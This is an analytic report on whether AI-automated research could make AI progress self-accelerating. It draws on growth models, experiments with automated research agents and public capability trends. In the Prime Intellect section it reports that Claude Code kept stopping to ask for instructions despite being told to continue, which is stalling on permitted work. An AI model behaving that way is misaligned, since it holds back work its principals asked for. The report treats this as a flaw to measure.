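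Three of the six ranges contain both 1.2 and 0.86, so the same evidence is consistent with both columns of the earlier table. The chess estimate leans towards a slowdown and the language-model estimate towards acceleration. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that chess has the most easily available data but is the field least like the one in question. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, uses default values of $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.32$, which give $r = 1.25$, and allows about a factor of ten of uncertainty in $\beta$. If that range is centred on the default on a log scale, $r$ lies between about 0.4 and 4.

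More data of the same kind would not fully settle this, because software improved while laboratories were also training ever larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress in pre-training was about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research input tripled every year, $r$ would be 0.83 at the largest scale and 0.37 at small scale. A laboratory that could no longer enlarge its training runs might therefore get less from its research than the historical record implies. But laboratories may have favoured methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year, and would look for different methods if they didn't.

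### When experiments need more chips

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and running more automated researchers doesn't provide those chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can stand in for another. If it is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra chips for experiments. The table shows what happens to total research input when the number of researchers rises and the chips for experiments stay fixed, in an invented laboratory where the two inputs start out equally important:

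| Increase in researchers | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers only doubles the research input. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for an explosion at different elasticities. If the elasticity is above 1, $r$ must still exceed 1. If it is below 1, $\beta$ must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. But in that case, a constant number of human researchers could also set off an explosion without help from AI.

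At an elasticity of exactly 1, $r$ has to exceed 1 divided by the weight of research labour in total input. An efficient laboratory spends on each input in proportion to the input's weight, so its budget gives a rough measure of that weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would mean that $r$ has to exceed 3. None of the central values in the table of estimates is close to 3, though three of the ranges extend that far. The weight of research labour could rise as laboratories spend more on running AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that spending.

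Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation from changes in their relative cost. Their results range from almost no substitution to easy substitution. Chan and colleagues trace the difference to whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software progress alone can't produce an explosion. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and better research could improve those extrapolations.

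Better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the compute needed for a useful experiment falls as fast as $A$ rises, the same chips can run proportionally more experiments, both inputs grow together, and the original condition $r > 1$ applies again. The case for a compute bottleneck therefore depends at least as much on the size of the experiments laboratories will need as on how many chips they own.

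### When people still do some of the steps

The growth law also assumed that AI does all the research. When it speeds up only some of the work, the remaining steps limit the total. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

Speeding up 40% of the work tenfold makes the whole $1/(0.6+0.04) = 1.56$ times as fast. Doing that 40% instantly would raise this to only 1.67, while speeding up 90% of the work tenfold would raise it to 5.3. At $\lambda = 0.6$, a research input 1.56 times as large raises the growth of software by about 31%. This increase happens once, and growth accelerates further only if AI takes over more of the work or does its share even faster.

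Tadepalli builds this into the growth law. He objects that in the standard version, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI either can or cannot do a given task. Software progress must then make automated researchers cheaper to run fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of ideas. It must also automate new tasks fast enough that the remaining human ones don't hold everything up. Automating new tasks isn't enough on its own, because the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more of them.

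To measure how quickly AI takes over new tasks, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the time skilled people took to complete 96 METR tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. If people did half the work today, they would do about 3% after three more doublings. This gives a return of 3.45 for automating tasks, well above the threshold of 1, compared with 1.07 for efficiency (see the table). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs.

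Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The figure depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, since explosions occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The automation result also relies on the strong assumption that the time a task takes a person determines whether AI can do it. Choosing between two research directions might take an experienced researcher ten minutes and still be among the last tasks a laboratory automates. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so the share of explosions would be lower if chips for experiments were a bottleneck.

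### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues follow one round of the loop using three measurable quantities instead of modelling individual tasks. The first is $r$, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research input both roughly tripled every year. The second is how much a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises when software efficiency doubles, which they infer from the relation between training compute and ECI to be about 4.5 points. The third is how much each point adds to research productivity. At 15% per point, 4.5 points nearly double research productivity, which is about enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency. Above that threshold, acceleration sustains itself even with no new chips or people.

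To estimate the actual speedup per ECI point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Later, staff Anthropic surveyed reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

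The conclusion is sensitive to each input. With Ho and Whitfill's value of $r$ for language models, 1.89, the threshold falls to about 8% and the loop is already just strong enough. The gain per point may also have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, also above the threshold. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would mean only 2% to 4% per point. In a July note on the paper, published by METR (2026), two of its co-authors call the calibration very loose and say the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on algorithmic progress. They can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

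Naam is more pessimistic, and calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, a gap that large corresponds to a total productivity gain of only 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points. Naam elsewhere cites a similar figure, a 1.6-fold rise in experiments per researcher at OpenAI. Much of the difference between the two calculations could therefore depend on whether researchers' reports of their own speed or counts of their experiments are the better measure of research output.

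As Noahpinion reports, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because ideas get harder to find whenever $\beta$ is above zero, and the loop can still speed up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. To triple software efficiency every year, a laboratory with human researchers would have to increase its research input 2.5-fold a year if $r$ were 1.2, and 3.6-fold if $r$ were 0.86. Costs rise in both cases, but Garicano and Imas disagree with Forethought about how fast they rise, and about how far spending on human researchers and larger training runs can replace research done by AI.

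The estimates in the table and the September calibration by Cunningham and colleagues all predate METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which found that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. This finding is mainly evidence about how much AI adds to research, the quantity on which the earlier work had the least information, and is much weaker evidence about $r$. At $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the pace takes about 3.2 times the research input whatever the value of $\beta$, and the pace could then rise further or fall back.

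### Delays, ceilings and new chips

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) argues that speed alone does not show whether AI progress has become a self-amplifying loop. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic, as the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation of models to the next. More money or staff can speed up progress without changing the number, and a loop that has just passed 1 may at first be too slow to notice.

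Burtsev's model also includes the time it takes for an improvement to become a better research tool. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and each generation takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most 44% a year, however much research the laboratory does in the meantime. If a generation takes three months, the limit is about 107%. Laboratories can also amplify each other's progress. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and pass on improvements worth another 0.4 to each other. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so the loop sustains itself across the two laboratories even though it would die out in either one alone.

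A feedback loop can sustain itself for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computation, perfecting the one AI can improve only doubles overall efficiency, and further progress depends on the other. They expect such temporary spurts of growth because AI will probably help more with some parts of model training than with others. They also think acceleration may come first in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, with much less effect on the wider economy.

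All these conditions assume a fixed number of chips, so AI progress could speed up even if they aren't met. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose AI did all the research and the chips running it multiplied at that rate. Even with $\beta = 0.7$, the value at which the loop slows down if the number of chips stays fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency would rise from today's level to six times the growth rate of the chips. Progress could therefore accelerate for years with $r$ below 1, as long as laboratories kept getting new chips quickly enough.

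## Experiments with automated and AI-assisted research

Researchers now have rough measurements of four things the theory leaves open: how much a search gains from running more trials at once, how well small improvements combine, whether those improvements still help in larger models, and how much AI speeds up the people who use it. Most of these measurements come from tasks that a computer can score, where AI systems do much better than in research generally.

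### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that searches for better computer programs by trying many candidates and building on the best. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate and scores it. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs into a prompt, and language models write new versions of them. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, stronger one supplies better ones. New programs that score well become available for later prompts, so a useful technique can spread from one program to many others.

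Google uses several of the results. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic operation in neural networks. This made one part of the training code for Gemini, Google's main AI model, 23% faster, but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because that part took up about 5% of the training time. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a case of AI speeding up the training of its successors, though only slightly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the field roughly triples its training efficiency each year, and a laboratory would need about 110 improvements of 1% to match that.

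In mathematics, the system matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 open problems and beat it on 20%. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) extended the list to 67 problems and included the failures. They say experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with conventional methods. The system's advantage was that a typical problem took people at most a few hours to set up, so they could try it on many.

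Georgiev and colleagues also tested parallel search on one problem, varying the number of threads from 2 to 20 and averaging the results over many runs. As the theory predicts, the system beat the best published result much sooner with 20 threads than with 2, but needed more calls to the language model in total.

A second comparison bears on whether many weak researchers can replace a strong one. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but it cost 15 to 30 times less per token, so running it many times was the cheapest way to beat the published result. On a harder problem in finite geometry, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. Mixing in some calls to a cheap model sometimes beat using only the best models, perhaps because the weaker model produced different approaches. If so, this would support the point that copies of one model tend to try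 the same approaches.

The approach doesn't depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar, openly available system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems and did well with models that anyone can download.

### Karpathy's autoresearch runs

AlphaEvolve mostly improved programs that a computer can test quickly. Karpathy's autoresearch agent worked on training a language model, which is closer to what AI laboratories do. Fortune reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made a small model train faster. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that these included fixes for a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism and for several poorly chosen settings that Karpathy had overlooked in code he had already tuned well.

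The agent found its changes on a 12-layer network. When Karpathy applied them together to a 24-layer one, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to his notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard*. Training was therefore about 12% faster, an average of 0.6% for each of the 20 changes, which the agent had found at a rate of one per 35 experiments. The notes give only the combined gain, so they don't show how much the changes overlapped.

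The yield varies between runs. Garry's List reports that in another of Karpathy's runs, the agent kept 29 changes from 276 experiments, about one in ten. A second round on the GPT-2 task cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65, a slightly smaller gain than the first. Two rounds are too few to show whether improvements were running out, and Karpathy had helped the second by telling the agent to look for ideas in another public project.

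nanochat's records also allow a comparison with human work on the same code. Less than a week before the first autoresearch record, Karpathy had cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mainly by switching to a different training dataset that another contributor had found. That made training 36% faster, about three times the gain from the agent's 20 changes. It wasn't a matter of effort alone, since Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, which started after people had already found this large improvement.

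The same records show that results from small models don't always hold for larger ones. An earlier batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, suited the 12-layer model but was half of what a 26-layer model needed. Results also vary by chance. When Karpathy trained the record-setting model of early March seven times with identical settings, three runs fell short of GPT-2's score. An agent that runs each experiment once will therefore sometimes keep a change that scored well only by chance, although Karpathy checked the final combination with five runs.

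Critics on Hacker News called autoresearch a reinvention of hyperparameter tuning, the long-established practice of having a computer search for the best numerical settings. One argued that standard methods would have found most of the changes much faster. Karpathy replied that the agent learns as it goes and can rewrite any part of the code. He added that its second round had produced new pieces of network design that helped. Both descriptions seem accurate, since the agent can do more than tune settings, but most of its gains so far have come from tuning.

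The Hacker News discussion also covered an attempt to run autoresearch on 16 chips instead of one. With one chip, the agent saw the result of each change before choosing the next. With 16, it ran about a dozen five-minute experiments at a time. One commenter calculated that it reached the same result in an eighth of the time, using twice as much chip time. If speed grows as a power of the number of chips, the exponent here is 0.75. That is a good speedup from parallel work, better than the 0.6 used as an example for the growth law. But it comes from a single comparison over a short search, when easy improvements were probably still plentiful.

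### Agents against a human record

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible, gives a longer history. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. On average, each record made training 4.6% faster. This is strong evidence that small improvements can add up to a large one, at least on a single task.

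Most of the improvement also came from fairly ordinary ideas. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain to changes it rated shallow or moderate, such as switching to a newly released software library. Applying existing techniques directly contributed a factor of 6.7, adapting them a factor of 3, and ideas invented in the competition a factor of 1.6. This favours automated researchers, which can read everything and try each technique. However, a third of the later records rested on newly invented ideas, compared with one of the first 20, perhaps because the competitors had used up many of the techniques they could borrow.

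AI agents shared the credit for only four records, none of them based on an idea that METR rated deep. One agent found that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. Four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially since recent human records looked similar. The history also leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show how many experiments each record took.

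Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports how two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did in a contest to train a network to a target accuracy in as few steps as possible. Entrants may change little except the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the network after each batch of examples. Over two weeks, the agents carried out about 10,000 training runs using 14,000 hours of chip time. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990.

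The agents beat the human record by 2% using methods that people had published. While they worked, other competitors kept posting new ideas and at one point overtook them, and the agents used those ideas in their next attempts. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ones.

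The agents also handled combinations badly. They tended to add components and seldom tested whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had them remove components one at a time, Claude Code's record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record, because some components had been doing harm. Claude Code also kept stopping to ask for instructions despite being told to continue, and Codex sometimes abandoned trials too early. Prime Intellect calls its experiments a lower bound on what such agents can do, which seems fair, since better instructions would fix some of these faults. It is much less clear whether better instructions would also produce new ideas.

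### Which improvements mattered in the past

The speedrun suggests that progress consists of many small improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the history of language models. They took a small modern model, replaced its components one at a time with older alternatives, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the individual innovations had improved efficiency less than twofold.

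They then tested the innovations together, including the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. If the gains had been independent, they would have multiplied to 21.7-fold. The measured gain was 7.9-fold, about two-thirds of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale. At that ratio, the ten 5% improvements from the earlier example would multiply to about 1.39 instead of 1.63.

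Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they trained larger, better models. Most of the other innovations gave about the same gain at every size. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

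Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, credit most of the gain in training efficiency to many incremental changes. Part of the disagreement comes from what each group counts. Gundlach and colleagues tested no innovations from after 2023 and ran no experiments on training data, which Patel and Han found to be the main source of recent progress in pre-training. Gundlach's largest models had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so the 88% figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The study's direct measurements are more reliable. These showed that the combined gains fell well short of the product of the individual gains, and that the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

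Parallel search on small models most easily finds small improvements that work equally well at every size, and Karpathy's changes carried over from 12 layers to 24. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements of this kind they measured give a combined gain of less than tenfold. An idea that becomes valuable only in large models may show little benefit in small ones, or even seem harmful, so an agent that scales up only the changes that do best in small experiments would discard it.

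Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean for automated research. Let $A$ be the quality of the available algorithms and $T$ the computation used for training. Analysts usually assume that capability is $A \cdot T$, so better algorithms always help. Suppose it is instead

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T.$$

If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing until the laboratory has more computation for training. A million automated researchers could then discover excellent algorithms years before anyone could benefit from them. The limit is probably less strict in practice, since the speedrun produced a 31-fold gain in a model too small to matter much at the frontier.

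Measured progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts, which makes training about twice as efficient at any size. The models' algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twofold relative to ordinary transformers. Since the algorithm is the same every year and only the computation increases, a fitted trend in algorithmic efficiency can rise exponentially even when nobody invents a new algorithm.

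### Research without a score

All the automated researchers described so far worked to improve a numerical score. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score rises a little with each small improvement, and that it sometimes performs poorly otherwise. Much of AI research has no such score. A researcher has to choose a question, decide what would count as an answer, and judge whether the result is interesting.

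In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tried two such cases, giving agents research questions from papers written for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

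Two rejections are weak evidence by themselves. NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions, so two typical human papers would both be rejected more than half the time. The original authors also knew how they had answered the questions, which may have made them harder to satisfy. The agents completed the engineering and still fell short, which is more informative because it shows that their weakness was in choosing and judging the research. Similarly, Prime Intellect's agents ran thousands of competent experiments but couldn't make a new idea work.

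OpenAI has tested its models on real tasks from its own research, and Naam reads the results as flat. If he is right, the models' rapid gains on benchmarks have not carried over to this work. Flat scores could also mean that the tasks are still too hard for partial progress to show up in the results. Naam's reading is therefore better evidence of what the models could do at the time than of how soon they will improve.

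Success on one problem also doesn't show that an agent learns to do research. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks mostly measure progress within a single problem, while its experiments test whether experience on one machine-learning task helps with the next. A human researcher who has spent a year tuning optimizers usually starts the next project with better guesses, but an agent that starts from nothing each time has to repeat experiments to arrive at them.

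### How much faster people work with AI

People still direct most AI research, so how much AI speeds them up matters more at present than what agents can do alone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this speed-up, a randomised trial by METR. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

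The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken 48, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

The trial showed that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a good reason for caution about surveys, including the one in which Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast. An error of the same size would reduce a fourfold speed-up to about 2.7-fold, but the trial can't be used to correct the surveys this way, because the error may be quite different with better tools or in other kinds of work. The developers in the trial also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add. Someone new to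 a project might have gained time with the same tools.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models appeared to make developers materially faster. But AI's effect became harder to measure as it became more useful. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it unaided.

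An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. A developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the study includes only one task that AI speeds up and five that it doesn't, and the measured saving drops to 8%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in the raw data.

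The second difficulty is that many developers now run several agents at once. Suppose a developer gives three one-hour tasks to three agents and finishes all of them after an hour and a half. Each task took 50% longer by the clock, but the developer did twice as much work per hour. A study that times individual tasks would report a slowdown. METR now regards this form of randomised trial as unreliable and is exploring alternatives such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

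### More code, fewer finished products

Field data avoid the problem of developers withholding tasks, because researchers can observe what people produce in their normal work, but researchers then have to decide what to count. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that didn't. The adopters produced much more code, but only temporarily. There were also lasting increases in the code's complexity and in automated warnings about possible faults. He and colleagues think these increases contributed to the later slowdown.

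Projects choose whether to adopt Cursor, so a team might adopt it just as a burst of work begins. That could explain part of the early rise, and matching similar projects can't fully rule it out. It explains the lasting increase in complexity less convincingly. The tools have also improved since, and a newer agent might clean up messy code that an older one left.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied AI's effect on software development from writing code to releasing software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads showed no corresponding increase. The apparent productivity gain therefore depends on whether it is measured by coding activity, releases or downloads.

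The formula for partial automation can explain why code increased more than releases. If writing code is about 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, releases increase by 30%. The remaining work includes deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it. But the same figures could arise in other ways. Developers might split their work into smaller pieces, which raises measured activity but not output. They might also put more improvements into each release, in which case the number of releases understates the gain. Downloads depend on how many people want the software, which a larger supply doesn't increase.

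AI research has a similar chain, from code to experiments to improvements that make a better model. The gap Naam pointed to at OpenAI between growth in tokens and growth in experiments is much wider and comes early in the chain. But unlike most software companies, a laboratory doesn't need the public to download an improvement for it to be useful. If one extra experiment finds a better training method, every later model can use it. Experiments are therefore a better guide to the pace of progress than code, and improvements that survive in the final model are an even better one.

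## Public trend data: whether progress has sped up

If AI and larger budgets are speeding up research, better models should eventually arrive faster. Two public series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, go back far enough to check this. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. It is much less clear that the rate has kept rising since then, and a forecast depends heavily on whether it has.

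### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon. The third was an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks in much the same way as the ECI. The fourth was a similar index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

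Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means a constant rate of progress. Two others allowed the rate to change once. One used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and for all other models. The other used a line with one bend, which a computer placed where it fit the data best. In the remaining five, the rate kept rising, gradually in some and fastest in the last, a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

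Flexible curves usually fit past data well whether or not they predict anything. So Epoch AI fitted each curve only to models released up to a certain date, measured its prediction error over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first test used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI also tried four ways of selecting the data, partly because frequent releases can look like fast progress. Finally, it dropped observations to see whether a different curve would predict best.

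Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictor used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving about two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as laboratories began using more computation for each answer and much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The study can't separate the effects of these three changes. The winning curve also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known that a new kind of model was coming and needed its own line. Testing the curve on held-back data doesn't remove that advantage. The study is therefore stronger evidence for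 the speed-up itself than for the claim that curve fitting could have predicted it.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the exception. Laboratories may not have trained their models for such a restricted setting, in which case the acceleration is narrower than it appears from the other measures. Alternatively, the benchmark may have too little data to reveal a change, since it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated are also limited, because they cover mostly programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers.

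### The ECI since 2023

Epoch AI also publishes the scores themselves, and the acceleration is visible without any curve fitting. The table gives the highest ECI score of any released model at the end of each half-year:

| End of | Best model | ECI | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 0 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3.8 |
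| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 12.7 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 4.8 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 7.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 7.4 |

The largest gain came in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. One of them, o1-mini, scored 6.6 points more than any earlier model. The best models without reasoning were improving by about 6 points a year, so this was more than a year's progress at that rate. Since then, the top score has risen at a nearly constant rate of 14 points a year.

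The early scores are uncertain, but probably not by enough to account for the apparent speed-up. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the frontier rose by 3 points a year using the central estimate for GPT-4, or by about 7 using the lowest value in the interval, which is still half the later rate.

In an earlier analysis with data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found that the ECI's rate nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Reasoning models don't easily explain the April date because they appeared only in September. Something else may have sped up progress first. But two fitted lines that have to meet can't reproduce a sudden jump, so the best fit may place the change some months too early.

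### One step up, or a rate that keeps rising

Progress can speed up once and then continue at the new rate, or it can keep speeding up. Over a few years the two can look almost the same. Suppose one index gains 6 points in its first year and 14 in every year after that. Another gains 6, 10, 14 and 18 points in its first four years, and its yearly gain keeps rising by 4 points. After four years both have gained 48 points, and their year-end totals have never differed by more than 4. Over the next four years the first index gains 56 points and the second gains 112.

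A gap of 4 points is hard to detect in the ECI, because the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is more than 6 points wide. After o1, the frontier gained 4.8, 7.6 and 7.4 points in successive half-years. Someone comparing the first two figures might report an acceleration, but the gain didn't grow again in the third half-year. The simplest description of these scores is a single step up in the rate of progress in 2024. In its April study, Epoch AI couldn't rule out a rate that keeps rising, because on each individual measure several curves of that kind predicted about as well as the separate lines, so it gave no precise growth rate.

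A third possibility is that the faster rate is temporary. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that laboratories could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, they can scale it up only as fast as their total computing power grows, so the essay predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no slowdown in the first half of 2026.

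Some newer evidence points towards a further speed-up. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what models can do when they have to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, so longer written reasoning can't explain the gains it finds. A trend fitted to data from 2019 to April 2026 gave a median forecast of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably reaches 15 to 40 minutes. But this is one model, and it solved nearly all the tasks, which makes the estimate imprecise. The plausible range runs from 8 minutes to an hour, all of it above the forecast for 2028.

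Public data also omit models that laboratories have not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. But he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

### METR's doubling times

METR's series also shows an acceleration, but its size depends on which models and tasks the analyst includes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table compares doubling times on the two sets of tasks, and its last column converts those from the newer set into yearly growth.

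| Models released since | Original tasks | Expanded tasks | Growth per year, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The shorter doubling times in the lower rows are evidence of acceleration, and they appear with both sets of tasks. Since the first row includes the recent fast years, growth before 2023 must have been slower than a doubling every 196 days. (METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their original scores in both columns.)

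The middle row shows how much the choice of tasks matters. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend through the same models steeper, and the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new set an improvement, which seems right, but the doubling time clearly depends too much on the choice of tasks to be a precise measure of AI progress.

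On the expanded tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 about five hours and twenty minutes. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to just over 12. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned on its time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If the doubling time shortened after the spring of 2026, the change would therefore be very hard to see in this series.

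### How far to trust the longest horizons

The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, METR has measured human times for only five of those 31, and no task takes longer than 30 hours. Estimates of the longest horizons therefore depend heavily on a few tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve.

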